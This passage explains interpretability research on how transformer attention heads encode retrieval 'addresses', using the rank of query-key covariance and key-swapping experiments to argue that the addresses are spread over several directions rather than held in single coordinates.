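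$$\Delta C=\mathbb E[qk^\top\mid\text{match}]-\mathbb E[qk^\top\mid\text{no match}]$$

Each entry in this matrix shows how one query coordinate and one key coordinate vary together when there is a match. The matrix's rank is the number of independent directions needed to describe it. If a head used only one coordinate of the query and one of the key, the matrix would have a single non-zero entry and a rank of 1. The researchers counted the directions that accounted for 99 percent of the matrix's squared size.

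Information about the order of the boxes usually had a rank of 2 or 3, while information about which object the question named had a rank of 9 or 10. A pattern of rank 10 needs at least ten coordinates, so no single key coordinate could carry the address of a named object in these heads. The pattern could still fit into exactly ten of a head's 128 coordinates, and the study didn't examine how widely the directions were spread across them.

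Lee and colleagues also swapped parts of the keys between the right box and a wrong one. Swapping only the directions for order, or only those for the named object, moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random sets of directions of the same size had a negligible effect. The directions therefore influence attention, although they don't explain all of the match scores.

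The same method found a rank of 1 for each of five broad categories, such as fruits and animals. A single direction like this could happen to coincide with a coordinate, so the study doesn't rule out a coordinate that responds to a category. Removing the massive values shows that the largest coordinates can be essential for finding a passkey in a text. But a coordinate that is large on most text can't by itself distinguish one word from another.

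The evidence favours addresses made of directions, usually several at once, over addresses in single coordinates. It comes mainly from artificial prompts and from heads that researchers selected for retrieving well. A direct comparison would use the same heads and swap one key coordinate at a time between the right and wrong boxes, then the best two, the best ten and so on. If swapping one coordinate moved attention as much as swapping the full set of directions, that coordinate would be a serious candidate for an address. None of these studies reports that test, and Dinh and colleagues did not run it on the dominant coordinates in their ranking.
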